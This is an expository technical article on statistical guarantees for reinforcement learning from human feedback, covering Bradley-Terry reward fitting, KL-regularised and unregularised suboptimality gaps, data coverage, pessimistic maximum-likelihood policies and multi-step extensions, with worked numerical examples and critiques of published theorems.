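# Suboptimality bounds for reinforcement learning from human feedback

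## Preference data, reward models and the suboptimality gap

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a statistical model turns the comparisons into a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn more of that reward. Because people can compare only a finite number of responses, the fitted reward contains errors, and a model trained on it will usually do worse than one trained on the true reward. The suboptimality gap measures this loss as the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Theorems about RLHF bound the gap in terms of the number of comparisons $n$, the number of reward parameters $d$, and how well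 the compared responses represent good ones.

The pipeline starts from the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on demonstrations written by people. The developers collect prompts, sample two or more responses to each, and ask a person which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The participant preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record how much better it was. The developers then fit a reward model to many such labels and train the policy on it, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that raises the probability of high-reward responses in small steps.

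Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, set this up as a contextual bandit. A prompt $x$ arrives from a fixed distribution $\rho$, the policy picks one response $y$, and the response earns one reward $r^\star(x,y)$. Nothing carries over to the next prompt, and a whole response counts as a single action however many words it has. They also assume that the reward is linear in known features:

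$$r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y),\qquad r^\star=r_{\theta^\star}.$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response, and $\theta$ holds the weights. In practice $\phi$ comes from a language model with its last layer removed, so $d$ is in the thousands. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Theorems stated in terms of $d$ hold $\phi$ fixed, so they describe a reward model in which only the last layer is trained. This is a simplification, since developers usually train the whole reward model, including the features.

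### What comparisons identify

The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to labels. It makes the probability that one response beats another equal to the sigmoid of their reward difference:

$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^\star(x,y_1)-r^\star(x,y_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward difference of 0 gives a win probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, and a difference of 2 gives 0.881. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by $e\approx 2.72$. The model also assumes that all annotators share one reward function, so it treats disagreement between them as noise.

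With a linear reward, fitting this model is a logistic regression on feature differences. Write $y_i^w$ for the response that won comparison $i$ and $y_i^l$ for the one that lost. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the parameter under which the observed labels are most probable:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\Big(\theta^\top\big[\phi(x_i,y_i^w)-\phi(x_i,y_i^l)\big]\Big).$$

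Its error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, as Zhu and colleagues prove, provided one measures the error along directions in which the compared responses differ.

That proviso comes from the form of the likelihood, which contains only reward differences. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0. Rewards of 101 and 100 predict the same 0.731, and so do −3 and −4, so no amount of data separates these cases. One can add any function $c(x)$ of the prompt to the reward without changing the probability of a single label. The scale is a different matter, because doubling the rewards moves the win probability from 0.731 to 0.881. (This relies on a sigmoid of known steepness. If the noise level of the annotators is unknown, the data determine rewards only relative to that noise.)

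The missing constant does no harm when choosing between responses to the same prompt, but a missing direction in $\theta$ can do a lot. Zhu and colleagues give an example with features $(1,1)$ for one response and $(1,0)$ for the other. The difference is $(0,1)$, so comparing the two gives information about the second weight but not the first. This doesn't matter if these are the only responses, since the first weight adds the same amount to both. But if there is a third response with features $(2,0)$ that was never compared with anything, its advantage over the second response equals the first weight, and the comparisons contain no information about that weight.

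To identify a single $\theta^\star$, Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero and bound the norm of the weight vector. When every response has its own weight, the sum constraint fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to all the weights, but it does not determine the weights in other directions that the comparisons don't cover.

### Two gaps

The simplest use of a fitted reward is the greedy policy, which gives each prompt the response with the highest score, $\hat\pi(x)=\arg\max_y r_{\hat\theta}(x,y)$. Write $V(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy over prompts from $\rho$, and $\pi^\star$ for the policy that maximises it. The suboptimality gap is then

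$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi).$$

Any constant $c(x)$ in the reward cancels in the gap, since both policies answer the same prompts. Reward errors that leave the chosen response unchanged don't affect the gap either. For example, suppose three responses have true rewards 1, 0.8 and 0. If the fitted rewards are 0.7, 0.9 and 0, the greedy policy picks the second response and the gap is 0.2. Fitted rewards of 5, 0.9 and 0 are much less accurate, but the gap is zero because the policy picks the first response.

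Practical systems rarely train a greedy policy. They add a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would seldom produce. The regularised value, with a weight $\beta>0$ on the penalty, is

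$$V_\beta(\pi)=V(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

and the policy that maximises it has a closed form:

$$\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r^\star(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r^\star$ and substitute the result into $V_\beta$. What comes out is

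$$V_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star_\beta)\big].$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^\star_\beta$. The same line gives an exact expression for the regularised gap, the loss in regularised value:

$$V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star_\beta)\big].$$

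Symbols vary between papers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses $\beta$, and Liu and colleagues use $\tau$. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) and *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) both bound the regularised gap and write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$. The closed form is also the starting point of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

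How far $\pi^\star_\beta$ moves from the reference policy depends on both $\beta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If two responses have rewards that differ by 1 and the reference policy produces both equally often, $\pi^\star_\beta$ gives the better one probability 0.731 at $\beta=1$ and more than 0.9999 at $\beta=0.1$. If the reference policy produces the better response only 1% of the time, these probabilities are 0.027 and 0.996.

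So a policy can have no regularised gap and still leave reward on the table. In the indifferent case with $\beta=1$, $\pi^\star_\beta$ gives the worse response 26.9% of the time, and its suboptimality gap is 0.269. In general, because $\pi^\star_\beta$ does at least as well as $\pi^\star$ on regularised value,

$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

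The last term does not shrink as $n$ grows unless $\beta$ shrinks too. A proof that the regularised gap goes to zero at a fixed $\beta$ is therefore not a proof that the suboptimality gap does.

Whether the regularised gap or the suboptimality gap is more relevant depends on the purpose of the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier theory for analysing greedy policies when real systems train with this penalty, and the regularised gap does match the objective those systems optimise. But using it means treating closeness to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as valuable in itself, which is reasonable if the developer wants to keep abilities the model already has. The suboptimality gap is more relevant when the penalty is only a guard against errors in the reward model.

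### How to read a finite-sample bound

A typical guarantee is the one that Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 for a pessimistic policy, meaning one that marks down responses the data cover poorly. Under a coverage assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This bound is non-asymptotic, meaning that it holds at every stated $n$. The failure probability $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a dataset on which the inequality fails. Making $\delta$ much smaller barely loosens the bound. With $d=4{,}096$, a $\delta$ of 0.05 adds about 3 to the numerator, and a $\delta$ of one in a million adds about 14.

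The constant $C$ is a bigger problem. In this compact form it depends on the range of the rewards and the quality of the coverage, and even the full theorem leaves a numerical constant unspecified. At $d=4{,}096$ and $n=100{,}000$, the square root is about 0.20. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative if $C$ is 1, but if $C$ is 10 the bound is about 2, which every policy satisfies. Bounds of this kind are good for seeing how the gap scales with $n$ and $d$, but poor for predicting its size in a particular system. Many papers drop constants by writing $O(\cdot)$, or both constants and logarithmic factors by writing $\tilde O(\cdot)$. Others bound the gap averaged over datasets, so their bounds don't include $\delta$.

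Some papers state the number of comparisons needed to reach a target error $\varepsilon$, called the sample complexity. To convert, set the bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solve for $n$. From $C\sqrt{d/n}=\varepsilon$ one gets $n=C^2d/\varepsilon^2$, and from $c/n=\varepsilon$ one gets $n=c/\varepsilon$. With every constant set to 1, the difference looks like this:

| Target error ε | Comparisons at a 1/√n rate | Comparisons at a 1/n rate |
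| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Fast rates tend to hold only above a threshold sample size. For the regularised gap with directly observed rewards, Zhao and colleagues proved in 2024 that no algorithm can guarantee a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ on every problem with fewer samples than about $\min\{1/(\beta\varepsilon),\,1/\varepsilon^2\}$ times a factor for the complexity of the reward class. The first term is smaller only when $\varepsilon<\beta$, so a smaller penalty $\beta$ means more samples are needed before the fast rate applies. Ji and colleagues have since sharpened this result for finite sets of prompts and responses, again with observed rewards instead of comparisons. Their $1/n$ rate applies once $n$ exceeds a multiple of $1/\beta^2$.

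A statement about a limiting distribution is a different kind of result. For the MLE it reads

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)\;\to\;\mathcal N\big(0,\,I(\theta^\star)^{-1}\big),$$

where the arrow means convergence in distribution as $n$ grows without bound and $I$ is the Fisher information, a matrix measuring how much one comparison reveals about each direction of $\theta$. There is no loose constant, since the covariance is exact. There is also no $n$ at which the statement guarantees anything, and it concerns the parameters, with the value of the trained policy still to be worked out.

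A finite-sample bound and a limiting variance can even rank two methods in opposite orders. When annotators rank $K$ responses at once, one can fit the full ranking or split it into pairs, as the InstructGPT developers did. In Zhu and colleagues' 2023 theorems, the finite-sample bound for the full ranking has an extra factor of $K^4$ under the square root. This makes the full ranking look worse, but comparing two upper bounds does not settle which method is better, and the full-ranking estimate has the smaller limiting variance. Zhu and colleagues attribute the conflict to a loose finite-sample analysis, which seems right.

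### Why held-out accuracy does not bound the gap

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it ranks the preferred response higher. Write $e(x,y)$ for the amount by which the fitted reward overestimates the true one. The greedy policy picks the response with the highest fitted reward, and it follows that

$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_x\big[e(x,\hat\pi(x))-e(x,\pi^\star(x))\big].$$

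This bound depends on only two responses per prompt, the one the policy chose and the best one, whereas accuracy is an average over all the pairs in the test set. For example, a reward model might rank 99 of 100 responses correctly relative to each other but place the worst response at the top. It would get 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs right, an accuracy of 98%, but the greedy policy would choose the worst response every time. If the test set omitted that response, the measured accuracy would be 100%.

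Training makes this sort of accident likely because it searches for high scores, including overestimates. The trained policy then produces responses that were rare or absent in the comparison data, and a good fit to that data guarantees least about the accuracy of their scores. More data of the same kind may not help. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the greedy policy based on the MLE has an expected suboptimality gap of at least 0.1 for every $n>1$.

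Experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each in turn as the true reward and measured how much of the attainable improvement a policy achieved when it was optimized using one of the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the top-scoring one, and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy still led to quite different policies.

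When they drew the test responses from the model they were about to train, the correlation rose only to 0.65 for PPO and fell to 0.64 for best-of-N. This is weaker evidence against the explanation from shifting distributions than it may seem, because the bound above concerns the responses the model gives after training, and these came from before it. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the winning responses in the test pairs were among the highest-ranked, and training moves the model towards such responses.

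In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies under PPO, but results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not reliably give a better policy, and that a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the policy towards longer answers. *R-Align* (2026) reports that label accuracy only weakly predicted the trained policy's performance for reward models that write out a rationale before judging.

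Part of the discrepancy comes from how the reward model affects the speed of training, not from statistical error. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. A much less accurate model that spreads those scores out can raise the true reward faster. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, add that some errors speed up training, such as a low score for a mediocre response on which the policy would otherwise stall. They built versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do to training. These usually correlated better with the final policy's quality than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. Bounds on either gap typically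 leave this problem out. Zhao and colleagues, for example, assume an oracle that returns the exact optimal policy for any reward.

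## Coverage, pessimism and the 1/√n guarantee

Methods that fit a reward model and then train on it choose a policy by maximising an estimate $\hat V(\pi)$ of its true value $V(\pi)$. Adding and subtracting this estimate for the best policy and for the learned one splits the suboptimality gap into three terms:

$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{V(\pi^\star)-\hat V(\pi^\star)}_{\text{underestimate of }\pi^\star}+\underbrace{\hat V(\pi^\star)-\hat V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimate of }\hat\pi}.$$

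The optimisation error is zero or negative if training finds the policy with the highest estimated value. PPO may not find that policy, and the error is then at most the difference between the highest estimated value and the estimated value of the policy PPO returns.

The other two terms come from errors in the reward, but the third is much more dangerous. The best policy $\pi^\star$ doesn't depend on the annotators' answers, so the first term is an error at one fixed policy. The learned policy does depend on them, because training favors high scores, including overestimates. Suppose one response has true reward 1 and an exact score, while $m$ others have true reward 0 and scores with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. Every score is unbiased, yet the greedy policy picks a response with true reward 0 16% of the time when $m=1$, 82% of the time when $m=10$, and almost always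 when $m=100$.

### The error in the fitted reward

Bounding either reward term requires a bound on the error in $\hat\theta$. Write $u_i=\phi(x_i,y_i^w)-\phi(x_i,y_i^l)$ for the feature difference in comparison $i$. The data covariance is the average outer product of these differences,

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_iu_i^\top,$$

and it is zero along any direction in which the compared responses never differed. Let $L$ bound the length of the feature vectors and $B$ the length of $\theta$. Two rewards can then differ by at most $2LB$, and the curvature constant is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over that range:

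$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that for any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le b_n,\qquad b_n=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},$$

where $\|a\|_A=\sqrt{a^\top A a}$ and $C$ is a numerical constant. (The lemma as printed has $LB$ in place of $2LB$ in $\gamma$, but the proof uses $2LB$, which is what the assumptions give.)

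The proof compares the slope of the average log-likelihood at $\theta^\star$ with its curvature. The slope is a mean of $n$ independent noise terms, and its length in the matching norm is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ in the norm given by $\Sigma$, so its peak is at most about $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$ away. A small $\gamma$ loosens the bound because win rates hardly change where the sigmoid is flat. For example, reward differences of 5 and 6 give win probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998, which take many comparisons to tell apart. The $\lambda$ is needed only to make the matrix invertible when some directions have no data. Setting $\lambda=(d+\log(1/\delta))/(B^2\gamma^2n)$ makes the two terms under the root equal, so $b_n$ still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

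### The pessimistic MLE

Pessimism means choosing the policy with the best worst-case value over all rewards that are consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm does this in four steps:

1. Fit $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood and compute $\Sigma$.
2. Form a confidence set of all weight vectors that satisfy the norm and sum constraints and lie within $b_n$ of $\hat\theta$ in the norm above.
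3. For each policy, compute the average features $\phi_\pi=\mathbb E_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))]$, subtract a fixed reference vector $v$, and let $\hat V(\pi)$ be the lowest value of $\theta^\top(\phi_\pi-v)$ over the confidence set.
4. Return the policy with the highest $\hat V(\pi)$.

If one drops the norm and sum constraints, the minimum in step 3 has a closed form:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top(\phi_\pi-v)-b_n\,\Lambda(\pi),\qquad \Lambda(\pi)=\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi-v)\big\|_2 .$$

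The first part is the policy's ordinary score, up to a constant. The second is a penalty that is large when the policy's average features point in directions with few comparisons. Because the penalty depends on an average over prompts, one cannot in general choose the responses separately for each prompt.

The guarantee follows from the three-term split. Subtracting $v$ lowers the true value of every policy by the same amount, $\theta^{\star\top}v$, so it cancels from the gap. Suppose that $\theta^\star$ is in the confidence set, which has probability at least $1-\delta$. Then $\hat V(\hat\pi)$ is a minimum over a set that includes the truth, so it cannot exceed the true value, and the third term is at most zero. The second term is also at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat V$. For the first term, let $\theta_-$ be the worst-case weight vector for $\pi^\star$. The term equals $(\theta^\star-\theta_-)^\top(\phi_{\pi^\star}-v)$.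 Both vectors lie within $b_n$ of $\hat\theta$, so they are within $2b_n$ of each other, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\,b_n\,\Lambda(\pi^\star).$$

This is Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues, who absorb the 2 into $C$. It bounds the suboptimality gap, with no KL penalty. They also prove that no method can improve the dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage by more than a constant factor.

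The only coverage term is the one for the optimal policy, so the theorem needs only single-policy coverage. The comparisons have to be informative along the direction $\phi_{\pi^\star}-v$, but not in other directions. If that vector has unit length and a fraction $p$ of the comparisons have a difference of one unit along it, while the rest have none, then $\Lambda(\pi^\star)$ is about $1/\sqrt p$ and the bound is the same as for $pn$ fully relevant comparisons. The proof also works with any other policy in place of $\pi^\star$, so if the data do not cover the best policy, the learned policy is still nearly as good as the best one they do cover.

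### Why the reference vector matters

Take again the two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Every comparison between them has the feature difference $(0,1)$ up to sign, so $\Sigma$ has a 1 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. With $v=0$, the coverage term for the first response is

$$\Lambda=\sqrt{\frac1\lambda+\frac1{1+\lambda}},$$

which is about 10 at $\lambda=0.01$, about 100 at $\lambda=0.0001$, and unbounded as $\lambda$ goes to zero. This ruins the guarantee. With $\lambda$ proportional to $1/n$, as above, $\Lambda$ grows like $\sqrt n$ and cancels the decline in $b_n$, so the bound never shrinks.

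If $v=(1,0)$, the features of the second response, then the difference is $(0,1)$ and the coverage term falls to $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$, which is at most 1, even though the data and the responses are unchanged. Setting $v=0$ required a worst-case estimate of the absolute reward, which comparisons do not identify, but choosing between the responses requires only the difference in their rewards.

Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. They also remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the resulting policy, which is true of a greedy policy. But the penalty in the pessimistic MLE depends on $v$, so changing $v$ can change the policy it selects, as happens in their own example of a failing MLE.

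### An instance where the plain MLE fails

The four-response problem mentioned earlier comes from Theorem 3.9 (2023). It has a single prompt and true weights $\theta^\star=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$:

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1, all with response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with response 1, and one with response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one, with response 2 |
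| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Response 4 is the best, although the data include no comparisons with it. The data still cover it because its advantage over response 3 equals the second weight, which is also the advantage of response 1 over response 2.

The first weight depends on a single comparison. There, response 2 is worse than response 3 by one unit of reward but wins with probability $\sigma(-1)=0.269$. When it wins, the likelihood increases with the first weight, and the MLE normally makes that weight positive. Response 1 then outscores response 4, and response 2 outscores response 3, both by the first weight. The greedy policy therefore picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.0. This happens about a quarter of the time, and the loss is well above the theorem's 0.1.

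The theorem states this for every $n>1$, but the proof in the appendix uses a concentration step that assumes $n>500$. The claim also holds for smaller $n$. At small $n$, response 1 can win so many of its comparisons that the second weight grows large and the bound on the norm forces the first weight below zero. The constraint implies that this happens with probability at most 2.1% (the peak is at $n=7$), so the expected gap is at least 0.26 for every $n>1$.

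The pessimistic MLE with $v=0$ avoids the mistake. As long as the confidence set contains $\theta^\star$, the worst-case values of responses 1 and 2 are at most −0.9 and −1.0. Response 3 has all-zero features, so its worst-case value is exactly 0. The policy must then pick response 3 or 4, and its gap is at most 0.1. The coverage term for response 4 is at most $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ (the appendix omits the square root), so Theorem 3.2 gives a bound that falls like $1/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues also simulated this instance 100 times at each of several sample sizes from 10 to 500. As the sample size grew, the MLE's parameter error shrank, but the gap of its greedy policy did not. The pessimistic policy's gap fell towards zero. The simulation used the same four responses, so it confirms the calculation but isn't evidence about language models.

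The instance supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, responses 2 and 3 are compared only once, however large $n$ is. If that pair made up a fixed 1% of the comparisons, the MLE would eventually get the first weight right, although language models can produce so many different responses that directions with one comparison or none are quite realistic. Second, the success of pessimism depends on the reference vector $v$. Responses 1 and 2 are by far the most common in the data, so the rule of thumb would set $v$ to the features of one of them. The value of response 4 relative to $v$ would then depend on the first weight, which only one comparison helps to estimate. With the confidence radius that the theorem prescribes, the pessimistic policy would choose response 1 or 2 and lose at least 1.0, which is worse than the plain MLE. This is consistent with Theorem 3.2, because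 the coverage term for response 4 now grows like $\sqrt n$. Pessimism therefore protects against losses relative to policies that the data cover from the chosen reference vector, but gives no protection if that vector is a bad choice.

### When the plain MLE is enough

For the greedy policy based on the MLE, the first and third terms combine into

$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top(\phi_{\hat\pi}-\phi_{\pi^\star})\;\le\;b_n\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_{\hat\pi}-\phi_{\pi^\star})\big\|_2 .$$

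The reference vector is unnecessary here because it cancels in the difference. But the last factor depends on the learned policy, which is not known in advance. Guaranteeing a small gap therefore requires bounding this factor for every policy that training might return, which is all-policy coverage. Under that assumption, the plain MLE also has a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$ and needs no pessimism. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about an invertible $\Sigma$ that covers all directions well.

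Relying on all-policy coverage can give a loose bound in high dimensions. A simple way to ensure such coverage is to require that the smallest eigenvalue $\mu$ of $\Sigma$ is not too small, which bounds the last factor by $2L/\sqrt\mu$. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ add up to at most $4L^2$, so $\mu$ is at most $4L^2/d$ and this bound on the factor is at least $\sqrt d$, which is 64 for 4,096 features. A dataset concentrated on the directions that matter for the optimal policy could have a coverage term near 1.

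### The size of the bound

The earlier example had 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons. If $C$, the coverage term and the leading 2 are all set to 1, and rewards differ by at most 5, then $\gamma=0.0066$ and the bound is about 30. No policy's gap can exceed 5, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this sample size. The table repeats the calculation for other reward ranges, leaving out the small contribution of $\delta$.

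| Largest reward difference | γ | Bound at n = 100,000 | Comparisons needed for a bound of a tenth of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.197 | 1.0 | 11 million |
| 2 | 0.105 | 1.9 | 9.3 million |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 30 | 370 million |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 4,500 | 2 trillion |

When the reward range is 5 or more, the bound is large mainly because of $\gamma$, the slope of the sigmoid at the largest reward difference that the assumptions allow. The bound uses this worst-case slope for every comparison. Most pairs that annotators see may have much closer rewards, and the slope for a pair with equal rewards is 0.25. If the bound used that slope for every comparison, it would be 0.8.

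The theorem is more useful for comparing ways to collect data. Doubling the share of comparisons in the relevant direction helps as much as doubling the dataset, while adding comparisons in unrelated directions does not help. If the method is pessimistic, covering the optimal policy matters more than covering everything.

The loose constants cause a practical problem because $b_n$ is an input to the algorithm, not just part of the analysis. A penalty of 30 on rewards with a range of 5 would outweigh the fitted reward and keep the policy close to the reference vector. Anyone using pessimism in practice has to choose a smaller penalty by experiment, and the theorem does not cover the resulting policy.

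### General reward classes

The argument so far measures errors in the parameters $\theta$, which works badly when developers train the whole reward model. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards, but their error bound then contains a term that depends on the second derivative of the reward and does not shrink as $n$ grows. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

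Working with reward differences instead of parameters avoids this problem. Let $\mathcal R$ be any class of reward functions that contains the true reward $r^\star$, and let $\mathcal N$ be its bracketing number, roughly the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within $1/n$. The confidence set now consists of every reward in $\mathcal R$ whose log-likelihood is within a multiple of $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$ of the maximum. With high probability it contains $r^\star$, and all its members predict the labels about equally well. Dividing the error in win probabilities by $\gamma$ bounds the error in reward differences, whose mean square on the data is at most a multiple of $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/(\gamma^2n)$.

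Coverage then measures how much larger the error can be on the responses of a policy $\pi$ than on the data. With $\Delta r=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$,

$$C(\pi)=\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta r^\star-\Delta r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[(\Delta r^\star-\Delta r)^2]}} ,$$

or zero if this is negative. Choosing the policy with the best worst-case advantage over $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives, by the same three steps as before and for some constant $c$,

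$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{C(\pi^\star)}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The reference policy here plays the role of $v$. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal N$ is about $d$ times a logarithm, so the bound matches Theorem 3.2 up to logarithmic factors.

Finding the worst case in an ellipsoid takes one line of algebra, but finding it among all neural networks that fit the data well enough is a constrained optimisation problem with no known efficient solution. FREEHAND, an algorithm from 2023, takes this approach. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, credit it with a guarantee under partial coverage but not with a tractable implementation.

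### Decisions over several steps

In a game or a robotics task, a policy makes $H$ decisions in a row, and each one affects the next state. Annotators compare whole trajectories. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards at each step, so the MLE is still a logistic regression, but on differences between summed features. If the developer knows the transition probabilities, the visit frequencies of each policy can replace the prompt distribution, and the pessimistic MLE has a bound of the same form.

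The horizon $H$ affects the bound through $\gamma$. Summed rewards can differ by up to $2HLB$, so $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with $H$. If rewards differ by at most 1 per step, going from 5 steps to 10 multiplies $1/\gamma$ by about 146. Zhu and colleagues' lemma omits the growing exponential from $\gamma$. This must be a mistake, because the printed value is above 1/3 and the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4. $\gamma$ depends on the range of the total reward, not on the number of steps as such. A language model's 500-token response with a single overall reward between 0 and 5 has the same $\gamma$ as a response of any other length with that reward range.

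Annotators could also compare single actions, judging each by the reward that would follow if the agent acted optimally from then on. The MLE then estimates $Q^\star$, the long-run value of each action, and the policy that is greedy with respect to this estimate does well under all-policy coverage. Pessimism is harder to add because a worst-case value for a policy $\pi$ requires a bound on the long-run values under $\pi$, and the comparisons only bound those under optimal play. Zhu and colleagues leave this case open.

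Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, learn from records of what a person chose at each step instead of from comparisons. They assume that the person picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value to that person, a model from econometrics called dynamic discrete choice. Their method fits these values by maximum likelihood, recovers the rewards by regression, and then plans pessimistically. The error in the estimated choice probabilities shrinks without any exponential factor, but the bound on the squared error in the values has an extra factor of $H^2e^{2H}$ times the square of the number of actions. Taking the square root still leaves a factor of $e^H$, which is about 22,000 for ten steps. As with $\gamma$, this happens because when a person almost never picks an action, a tiny error in its probability corresponds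 to a large error in its value.

Li and colleagues claim that their method needs only single-policy coverage and that Zhu and colleagues' algorithm implicitly assumes sufficient coverage of the data. The second claim is fair for the plain MLE, but Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 requires coverage of the optimal policy only.

### Pessimism that developers can train

To make pessimism trainable, one can replace the confidence set with a penalty, so that the worst-case reward may be anything but pays for fitting the data badly. Wang and Zhou do this for multi-step problems in which the transition probabilities are unknown too. Their algorithm first fits a reward model and a transition model by maximum likelihood. In each round it looks for the models that make the current policy's advantage over the reference as small as possible, with penalties for departing from the fitted ones. It then moves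 the policy towards actions with higher value under those worst-case models. After $T$ rounds it returns an even mixture of all the policies it has passed through. For rewards up to $R$ and any comparison policy $\pi$, the gap $V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)$ is at most of order

$$R\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}+\frac{R\,C_R(\pi)}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_R/\delta)}{n}}+R\,H\,\big(C_P(\pi)+M_P\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{n}} .$$

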